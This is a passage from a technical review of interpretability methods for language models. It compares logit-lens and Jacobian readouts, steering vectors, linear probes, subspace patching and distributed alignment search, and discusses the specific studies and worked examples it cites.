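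Replacing the whole state at the city changed the answer only up to layer 24, and replacing it at the last position changed the answer only from layer 25 on. This shows when the information moves, a change Zahedi and colleagues call the handoff. They conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city, not the copy at the last position.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, because an edit at the city can reach the output only if later positions use it. The second half is less certain. On the Dallas prompt, the swap at the last position made the model answer "California", so the edit reached the output, but it may have overridden whatever the model would have computed from the new state. A weaker swap at that position would be a fairer test.

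For cities outside the US, swapping the country at the city's position redirected nearly every answer, which suggests that the model uses the country to find the capital. The lens results seem to point instead to a memorised direct link from city to capital, because at the last position the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 percent of cases.

### Directions for writing and directions for reading

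The stored unembedding directions and the directions the Jacobian lens carries back to an earlier layer are good for different edits. Zahedi and colleagues compared them on prompts with five worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals.

| Edit | Unembedding direction | Jacobian direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last position towards a capital: works for 90% of items | from layer 7 | from layer 28 |
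| Swap the country at its own position, layer 20 | 2% | 73% |
| Swap the product at its own position to change the company, layer 21 | 16% | 45% |

For the same word, the unembedding direction and the Jacobian direction are almost perpendicular in the lower half of the network. Their average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The unembedding direction corresponds to outputting the word at this position. The Jacobian direction represents information that later layers usually turn into the word, so it suits edits to information that other positions will read.

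If an edit with the stored token directions fails at layer 20, that is weak evidence that the word is absent or unused there, because the same edit with carried-back directions might succeed.

Carried-back directions can also fail. On prompts that asked for an antonym or a French translation, swaps with either kind of direction worked at most 7 percent of the time, while replacing the whole state at the word worked 80 to 88 percent of the time. The Jacobian lens ranked these words about 200th at their own position at layer 4, but it ranked country names first or second from layer 1. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only a word's consistent effects, which fits the cancellation problem Ostrow and colleagues describe. So it is worth checking that the lens can read a word before using its direction for a swap.

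The answer was sometimes readable before the model had written any of its reasoning. For questions about a single fact that the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt 92 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for puzzles about putting objects in order. This experiment included no edits, so it doesn't show whether the model used the early answer or worked it out again in the written steps.

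### Splitting a steering vector

A subspace can also show which part of a steering vector changes the prediction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* applies this idea to a vector meant to change whether a model classifies a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states of prompts with one correct answer and those of prompts with another, taken just before the model answers.

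The letter C stood for "expected" when the vector was built. The study then reassigned the letters and added the same vector again. If the vector carried the meaning "expected", it should have favoured the new letter for "expected", but across four models it mostly continued to favour C.

The study split the vector into a part inside the subspace of letter gradients and a part outside it, then added each part separately. The subspace has 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. The effects below are average changes in the difference between two options' probabilities.

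| Part added | Share of squared length | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Inside the subspace | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Outside the subspace | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Random vector inside, equally long | 15.4% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The part inside the subspace retained 96.3 percent of the effect on the old letter. Stretching the outside part to the length of the whole vector raised its effect only to 0.003. The random vectors show that the vector has to point the right way within the subspace, not just lie inside it.

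Much of this result follows from how the subspace was built. For a small edit $v$, the change in a letter margin is approximately $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that margin. If a subspace contains $g$, the part of $v$ outside it contributes nothing to $g\cdot v$. The subspace captured 93 percent of the squared gradient on separate prompts, so we would expect the part of $v$ inside it to retain nearly all the effect. A similar triviality holds at the last layer, but this one occurs about three quarters of the way through the network.

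Two of the findings could have turned out differently. A few directions worked on prompts that weren't used to choose them, and removing the letter component didn't reveal a strong effect on meaning in what remained. The vector seems to have carried little of the intended judgement in the first place, at least on this dataset. On another dataset about everyday morals, the average effect across models followed meaning more than letters.

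The study also tried the difference between two letters' unembedding directions, scaled to the length of the steering vector. It shifted the old-letter margin by 0.152, compared with 0.215 for the steering vector and 0.417 for the average gradient. At this depth, the unembedding difference therefore had only a little over a third of the effect of the average gradient, which takes the remaining layers into account.

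### Three dimensions of one attention head

*HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) derives its subspace from the output of a single attention head. The study gave four models factual multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Each question followed either a neutral sentence or a persuasive passage for a wrong answer. The study kept the questions where persuasion made the model switch to that answer. Replacing one head's output with its value from the neutral run often restored much of the correct answer's probability. In Llama-3-8B, the most influential head was in layer 17 of 32.

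Sun and colleagues built the subspace by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to this head's outputs on neutral and persuasive prompts. The outputs formed four clusters, one per letter. Four options have three independent differences among them, and the first three directions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in Llama and 70 to 81 percent in the other models.

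They then replaced the head's whole output, only its projection onto the three directions, or only the rest of the output. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the correct answer for each replacement, in percentage points.

| Model | Whole output | Three dimensions | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 50.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.9 | 80.0 | −0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 36.4 | 33.8 | 1.0 |
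| Qwen-3-4B, two heads together | 79.7 | 81.7 | 0.3 |

This is good evidence that the three dimensions matter. The edits took place well before the last layer, and the rest of the output, which contains 15 to 30 percent of the variation, had almost no effect. Principal component analysis also doesn't use the answer's probability, so it doesn't favour directions with a large effect on it. The basis was fitted to the same prompts used in the test, but three dimensions leave little room to fit individual prompts.

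A further test suggests that the head copies an answer rather than computing one. Sun and colleagues replaced only the head's attention pattern, which determines how much it takes from each position. In Llama, this raised the correct answer's probability by 42 points. The persuasive passage had changed which option the head attended to, and the head copied that option's letter.

In this setting, the model chooses between the answers partly at the option tokens, before the result reaches the last position. A readout subspace applied only at the last position would show the chosen letter appear but not how the model chose it. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear whether answers in ordinary text depend on so few heads.

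### Removing a subspace and putting it back

Shao and colleagues tested a subspace shared by several tasks. They recorded hidden states at one layer while the model generated text, subtracted each task's average from its hidden states, and applied principal component analysis to the pooled states. They kept a direction only if it accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the variance in every task. In Llama-2-7B, this gave 32 directions at layer 10.

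Removing these directions during generation lowered accuracy on questions with fixed answers from 44.1 to 28.5 percent, while removing matched control directions left accuracy close to the original. In a separate comparison across seven tasks, removing a subspace estimated from states during generation lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points. Removing one estimated from states computed while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even though both removals took place during generation. A subspace fitted at one stage of processing may therefore be the wrong one for another.

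The tests that restored the removed part are less informative than they appear. Among questions whose answers changed after the removal, putting the removed part back throughout generation recovered the original answer in 100 percent of cases. This was guaranteed, because subtracting a vector and adding it back gives the original state. Restoring the part outside the subspace recovered 0 percent, but the removal had not changed that part.

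In a more informative test, Shao and colleagues inserted the subspace component from a different question, sometimes from a different task. On a set of maths questions, this recovered the original answer about as often as the question's own component did, so the component can't be what distinguishes one answer from another. Random vectors of the same size inside the subspace recovered far fewer answers, so the model does seem to depend on something specific there that is similar across questions.

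Much of the damage may come from losing a component that is nearly constant across questions. The directions come from states with the task average subtracted, but the removal sets the whole projection to zero, including the average. Replacing the projection with its average would show how much of the damage remains when only the differences between questions are removed.

Shao and colleagues also divided the 32 dimensions into a three-dimensional readout slice and a 29-dimensional core. Removing the slice left accuracy at 44.9 percent, while removing the core lowered it to 27.3 percent. So at layer 10, most of what the model uses from this subspace lies outside the slice they associate with the output. But the core has nearly ten times as many dimensions as the slice, so a fairer comparison would remove three core directions at a time.

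### Does the logit lens predict where steering works?

If the stored token directions matter at a layer, the accuracy of the logit lens there might predict whether a steering vector will work. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using tasks with one-token answers. The steering vector was the average state of prompts with a chosen answer minus the average state of the other prompts. Billa added it to the states of the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

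Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy and the steering effect rose together, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 for five kinds of task. But both also increased with depth, and after controlling for layer number, the correlation over all tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.51. For geography questions, it was no longer clearly above zero.

Another measurement raises doubts about how specific the prediction is. Billa calculated how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change to the state. This measure uses no answer tokens, yet it correlated with steering about as strongly in the opposite direction, at −0.71 overall and −0.99 for arithmetic. Without a comparison that controls for depth in both measures, it is hard to tell how much the token directions add.

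The comparison between concepts is more convincing. Billa built 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers, similar templates and balanced groups. Across these sets, the highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect, at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For example, the lens identified a place's continent with an accuracy of about 0.7, and steering in Llama-8B raised the chosen answer's probability by 0.77. For whether a number is odd or even, accuracy was below 0.05 and the steering effect was typically below 0.01. In a more varied collection of tasks, however, the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily have been due to chance.

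Billa explains the link through the output matrix. If the difference between two groups of states points along the right token's direction in that matrix, adding it raises that token's score directly. Lens accuracy is therefore a sensible guide to this kind of steering. It is a poor guide to whether any edit at all can work. In the two-step questions about capitals, for example, swaps at the city succeeded at layer 18, although the logit lens typically couldn't read the country there until layer 24.

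### Dormant pathways

An edit inside a subspace can change the prediction through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection to subspace patching in 2023. Shao and colleagues cite the problem as one reason for their matched controls.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, but no later layer reads it. A second coordinate is always 0, but a later layer would favour "Paris" if it became negative. Now take the subspace along (1, 1) and swap the Eiffel Tower's projection into the Colosseum run:

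| Edit to the Colosseum state (1, 0) | New state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swap inside the subspace | (0, −1) | favours "Paris" |
| Swap in the complement | (0, 1) | opposes "Paris" |
| Replace the whole state | (−1, 0) | none |

The first swap changes the prediction through the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts and is never active in a normal run. Within the subspace, the prompts differ only in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the prediction. The swap therefore doesn't prove that the model stores the city in this subspace.

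Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this objection defines an illusion too broadly, because the definition also covers explanations most people would accept. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. The dispute mainly concerns subspaces learned by optimising an intervention, where a search for large effects can find such combinations of directions.

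The reply weakens the claim that these illusions are common, but the example is still possible, and running all three edits helps to detect it. A swap inside the subspace is suspicious if it works much better than a full replacement, especially if swapping the complement has a large effect in the opposite direction. In the study of attention heads, the three-dimensional edit in Gemma exceeded the full replacement by 14 points, but swapping the complement lowered the probability by less than one point. This looks quite different from the example, where the two effects cancel.

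Subspaces built from differences between token directions are partly protected against dormant pathways. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states, then $(w_a-w_b)\cdot P\Delta$ equals $(w_a-w_b)\cdot\Delta$. Before normalisation, the swap therefore has the same direct effect on the margin as replacing the whole state. A dormant pathway could still contribute through the responses of later layers, which are also what make an early edit informative.

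### When later layers repair the damage

Conversely, a subspace can matter even if removing it has no effect. Sun and colleagues note that later parts of a model can compensate for an intervention, which other researchers have called the Hydra effect. Suppose a head at layer 20 adds the "Rome" direction to the hidden state, and another at layer 24 adds it only if the state doesn't already favour "Rome". Removing that direction after layer 20 would leave the answer unchanged, even though the first head normally supplies it. Guda's single rotation had so little effect partly because of this kind of compensation.

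The two heads in Qwen-3-4B may really compensate for each other. Restoring the whole output of one head raised the correct answer's probability by 28 points, and restoring the other raised it by 36. Restoring both together raised it by 80, which is 16 more than the sum of the separate effects. The excess could also come from the softmax, because probabilities don't change in proportion to logits. Comparing logit margins would therefore be more informative.

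To test whether later layers compensate for an edit, a researcher can make the edit while holding those layers' updates at their original values. If the margin changes in this case but not when the later layers can respond to the edit, they are cancelling it. Another option is to remove the subspace at every later layer, but near the output the result is trivial, as it is at the last layer, because the edit deletes the margins directly.

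## Do linear probes and subspaces learned from interventions find the same directions?

Linear probes and subspaces learned from interventions usually find different directions because the two methods select directions by different criteria. A probe finds directions along which hidden states differ predictably. A subspace learned from interventions contains directions along which changing the hidden state strongly affects the output. The directions of a readout subspace come straight from the output matrix, without using either criterion. The three methods can therefore give different directions at the same layer even when each works as intended.

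### Comparing a probe with the readout

For a fair comparison, both methods should use the same candidate answers. Suppose every prompt has one of five cities as its answer. At each layer, we train a probe to predict which city the model ranks highest in its final output. The label should be that city even when it is wrong, because the logit lens also tracks the model's ranking. The probe has one weight vector per city, and the differences between these vectors span four dimensions, the same number as the readout subspace.

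We can then compare three things at each layer:

- how often each method picks the model's final choice on new prompts
- the principal angles between the two subspaces
- how much the final margins change when we remove each subspace from the hidden state

An angle means little without its chance value. In 4,096 dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces are about 88 degrees apart on average.

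Even a large angle can be misleading, because a probe's weights also cancel noise. In an invented example, one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for "Rome" and −1 for "Paris", plus noise that varies from prompt to prompt. A second coordinate equals a tenth of that noise. The output matrix uses only the first coordinate, so the readout direction is (1, 0). The best probe subtracts ten times the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −10).

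This probe is always right, yet its direction is 84 degrees from the readout direction, even though the two cities differ only along the readout direction. Removing the probe's direction removes only 1 percent of the city signal that the output matrix reads. The difference between the average states for the two cities is (2, 0), which points exactly along the readout direction, so the angle between this difference and the readout direction is also worth reporting.

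### What control tasks guard against

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to test for this. In a control task for part-of-speech tagging, every word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always have tag 7. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar tagging accuracy.

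The right control for a probe depends on what else could predict its labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where position alone could predict the label. One of its controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a next-token probe, we could likewise shuffle the labels among prompts that end in the same word.

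Low selectivity is harder to interpret because accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes by selectivity because this favours probes that are bad at memorising, and a simple probe can miss information that is present. Their objection matters less here because the readout is also linear, which makes a linear probe the natural comparison.

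Control tasks also say nothing about whether the model uses what the probe reads.

### A count that the digit logits miss

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found a wide gap between probe and readout when models count. Qwen3-8B read short passages followed by questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?". Garcia averaged the hidden states at the positions that mention the animal and fitted a linear regression to predict the count. The regression reached an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This means a typical error of about 0.2 on the six counts in the data, which ranged from 1 to 12, so rounding would nearly always give the right number.

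Garcia then applied the logit lens to the same averaged states and considered only the numbers from 1 to 20. The correct count ranked first most often at layer 21, where it did so 23.4 percent of the time. Always answering "3" would have scored about 17 percent, since the six counts were equally common.

The averaged states make this gap look larger than it is. No position in the model has an averaged state, so the model never applies the output matrix to one. The states in the average also come from positions where the model is predicting the word after "cats", so there is little reason for the count to appear in their logits.

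The last position, where the model produces its answer, is a better place to compare the two, and the gap there is still large. The lens was right up to 41.6 percent of the time. A probe at layer 2 gave the correct count 96 percent of the time after rounding, though on a different set of prompts with counts from 1 to 9.

It is less clear what information the probe uses. On the averaged states, it already reached 0.977 at layer 0, so it may be predicting the count partly from simple cues, such as where in the passage the animals appear. Garcia's shuffled-label control gave an R² below zero, which rules out fitting noise but not the use of such cues.

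Garcia also measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding directions of the numbers. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions. High dimensionality alone doesn't explain such small values, because the cosine reached 0.115 for a probe trained on the token the model was about to predict.

Because the probe's direction is nearly orthogonal to the output directions, moving the hidden state along it has almost no direct effect on the number logits. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count in a direction that the output matrix can't convert into number logits. The angles are weaker evidence for this than they seem, partly because of the noise-cancelling problem. At the last few layers, the difference between average states had a cosine of 0.038 with the output directions, which is about three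 times the random value but far below 0.115.

The cosines are also for individual digits, but the choice between two digits depends on the difference between their directions. Because the digit directions have an average cosine of 0.735 with each other, a probe direction with a cosine of 0.032 to each of two digit directions could have a cosine of about 0.09 to their difference.

Garcia's repair gives the strongest reason for caution. Training small additions to the attention weights raised accuracy in free generation to 83 percent on a mix of three tasks, but the average cosine at layer 2 stayed at chance (0.009 before training and 0.007 after). A model can therefore answer well with an orthogonal count direction in an early layer, as long as later layers translate it.

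In another repair, Garcia retrained only the unembedding directions of the nine digits. Accuracy rose from 14 to 61 percent when the model had to choose among the digits, but was 0 percent in free generation. Garcia treats this as a causal test that locates the fault in the output matrix. But retraining those nine directions amounts to fitting a linear classifier to the final hidden states, so the gain mainly confirms that the count can be decoded from those states.

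### Following the gradient of a margin

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, find a direction without training a probe. After "The key", for example, the model might prefer "is" to "are" as the next word. Their method computes the gradient of the margin of "are" over "is", the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises that margin fastest. It then moves the state along the gradient and recomputes the gradient at the new state, repeating this 30 times in the experiments.

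For tokens *a* and *b*, the gradient at layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell=\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial h_\ell}\right)^{\top}(w_a-w_b)$$

where $u$ is the normalised final state. At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, the matrix of derivatives is the identity and the gradient is simply $w_a-w_b$, the readout direction. (Normalisation rescales the gradient and removes its component along the state itself.) At earlier layers, the matrix includes everything the remaining layers do to a small change. Unlike the Jacobian lens, this method uses the matrix for the current prompt, so effects that differ between contexts don't cancel.

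Using the margin matters because a step that raises the target's logit can raise a competitor's logit more. Suppose the target "are" has the direction (1, 0) and "is" has (2, 1). A step of length one along (1, 0) raises the logit of "are" by 1 but that of "is" by 2. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, at the last layer, a step along the difference between the two directions raises the margin at least as much as any other step of the same length.

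Khorasani and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about earlier layers, because they edit the last layer by default. At that layer, the edit favours the target token by construction. They score the edit with separate probes instead of the model's output. On Wikipedia sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe for the subject's number gave the new value an average probability of 0.94 after the edit, compared with 0.74 when the method raised only the target's logit.

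This suggests that the probe and the readout overlap at the last layer, but doesn't show how much. With a step size of one, 30 steps add 30 times the difference between the token directions. A change that large could move the state across the probe's boundary even if the probe and readout directions overlapped only slightly.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a subspace from swaps. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as one about the Colosseum and one about the Eiffel Tower. It swaps the projection onto a trial subspace from the second run into the first and checks whether the output becomes the second prompt's answer. It then adjusts the subspace to make that answer more likely, and repeats this over many pairs while the model's own weights stay fixed. With an orthonormal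 basis $U$, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\big(y_{\text{source}}\,\big|\,h+UU^\top(h_{\text{source}}-h)\big)\right]$$

The earlier example, in which a later layer breaks a tie, shows how this method differs from the others. The layer-20 states are (3, 3, 4) for the Colosseum and (3, 3, −4) for the Eiffel Tower. The table gives the direction each method finds at layer 20 and the final margin after swapping the Eiffel Tower's component along that direction into the Colosseum run. Without a swap, "Rome" leads by 2.

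| Method | Direction | Margin of "Rome" over "Paris" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | (1, −1, 0) | 2 |
| Probe | (0, 0, 1) | −2 |
| Margin gradient | (1, −1, 0.5) | −2 |
| Direction with the largest swap effect | (1, −1, 2) | −6 |
| Replacing the whole state | | −2 |

The probe finds height because the two prompts differ only in height. The gradient is mostly horizontal because horizontal changes affect the margin more. The direction with the largest effect combines the two. It turns the large difference in height into a horizontal change in the state, which gives "Paris" three times the lead it has in the real Eiffel Tower run.

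A subspace optimised for causal effect can mislead in this way. The search found a version of the patching illusion described in the previous section, and the loss above would favour it because a larger margin makes "Paris" more probable. Replacing the whole state exposes the problem here. Training the subspace to match the source prompt's actual margin, rather than to maximise the probability of its answer, should also help.

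### Dates and durations

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared a probe with a learned subspace on questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. Gemma 2 2B answered 42 percent of them correctly. At layer 1, a linear probe predicted a date's position on a circular year, where December 31st is next to January 1st, with an R² of 0.981.

Fadnavis and colleagues describe their learned subspace as the result of distributed alignment search, but they trained it by removal, not by swaps. The search looked for four dimensions whose removal most reduces the probability of the correct answer. (The printed objective has the opposite sign, but the reported results fit only this version.)

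| Four dimensions removed at layer 1 | Loss of accuracy, in points | Mean angle to the learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
| Random | 0.04 | 87.6° |
| Directions of greatest variation | 18.5 | about 87° |
| Learned subspace | 42 | |

Removing the probe's directions made almost no difference, while removing the learned subspace left no correct answers. The angle between the two was no smaller than expected by chance. Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the comparison on single-digit addition, with only 25 prompts. Removing the directions of a probe with a perfect R² again had no effect, while removing a learned subspace lowered accuracy from 100 to 32 percent. Removing learned subspaces also greatly reduced accuracy on date questions in three other models.

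They explain the large angle by what each method optimises. The probe depends on how the hidden states vary and correlate with the date, while the learned subspace depends on how sensitive the output is to changes. To test this, they built a subspace from gradients of the loss on the correct answer. Its angle to the learned subspace was 85.3 degrees, slightly closer than chance, and removing it lowered performance by 6 points.

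The angle to the learned subspace can't replace the removal test. The directions of greatest variation were about as far from that subspace as random directions were, yet removing them caused a drop of 18.5 points.

The probe also reads something simpler than its R² suggests, since by our calculation knowing only the month would give an R² of about 0.98. In Pythia 1.4B, a similar probe reached 0.956 before the model was trained, presumably because even random layers preserve which month name is in the prompt. The probe also predicts a date, while the answer to the question is a duration. A probe for the duration would be a fairer comparison, but none of the seven targets that Fadnavis and colleagues tested was a duration.

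The noise-cancelling problem alone doesn't explain their result, because LEACE, which is designed to erase everything a linear probe could use, also left accuracy intact. But according to the implementation notes, the removal took place at the position just before the answer. Little information about the dates may have reached that position by layer 1, in which case removing it would hardly affect accuracy.

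The learned subspace also seems to contain more than the calculation of durations. It held about 3.8 percent of the hidden state's squared length, compared with 0.1 percent for the probe and 0.2 percent for random subspaces, so the controls weren't matched for size. When it was removed, the model no longer began its answers with a number.

The loss on the correct answer reached about 105 nats. A model with no information about the dates that guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a loss of 5.9 nats, so the removal must have actively suppressed the correct answer. The learned features closest to the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be", not to dates.

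The removal didn't damage the model in general. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on simple addition and counting, although it fell from 37.5 to 27.5 percent on subtraction. On duration questions with a different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5 to 8.5 percent, so at least part of the effect carries over to new phrasings.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

Any answer that the readout identifies among fixed candidates is also decodable, so six patterns are possible. Two of the examples use the Jacobian lens instead of a trained probe.

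| Readout | Probe | Intervention changes the answer | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The information is already in the form the output matrix reads, and later layers keep it | A place's continent in Billa's steering tests |
| yes | yes | no | Another pathway supplies the answer, or later layers cancel the edit | An invented case: a later head restores "Rome" after its removal |
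| no | yes | yes | Later layers translate the information | The country at the city's position in Gemma, at layer 18 |
| no | yes | no | The model doesn't use the information there, or has other copies of it | The day of the year in Gemma 2 2B |
| no | no | yes | The edit adds information that the state did not contain | Pushing Gemma towards the capital of another country at layer 7 |
| no | no | no | The information is absent, or all three tests miss it | The word "The" before "Colosseum", where the model hasn't yet seen the landmark |

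A "no" is usually weaker evidence than a "yes", since a probe may fail because it had too few training prompts or because the information isn't encoded linearly. The fourth pattern is the easiest to overinterpret, so it is worth training a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is gone.
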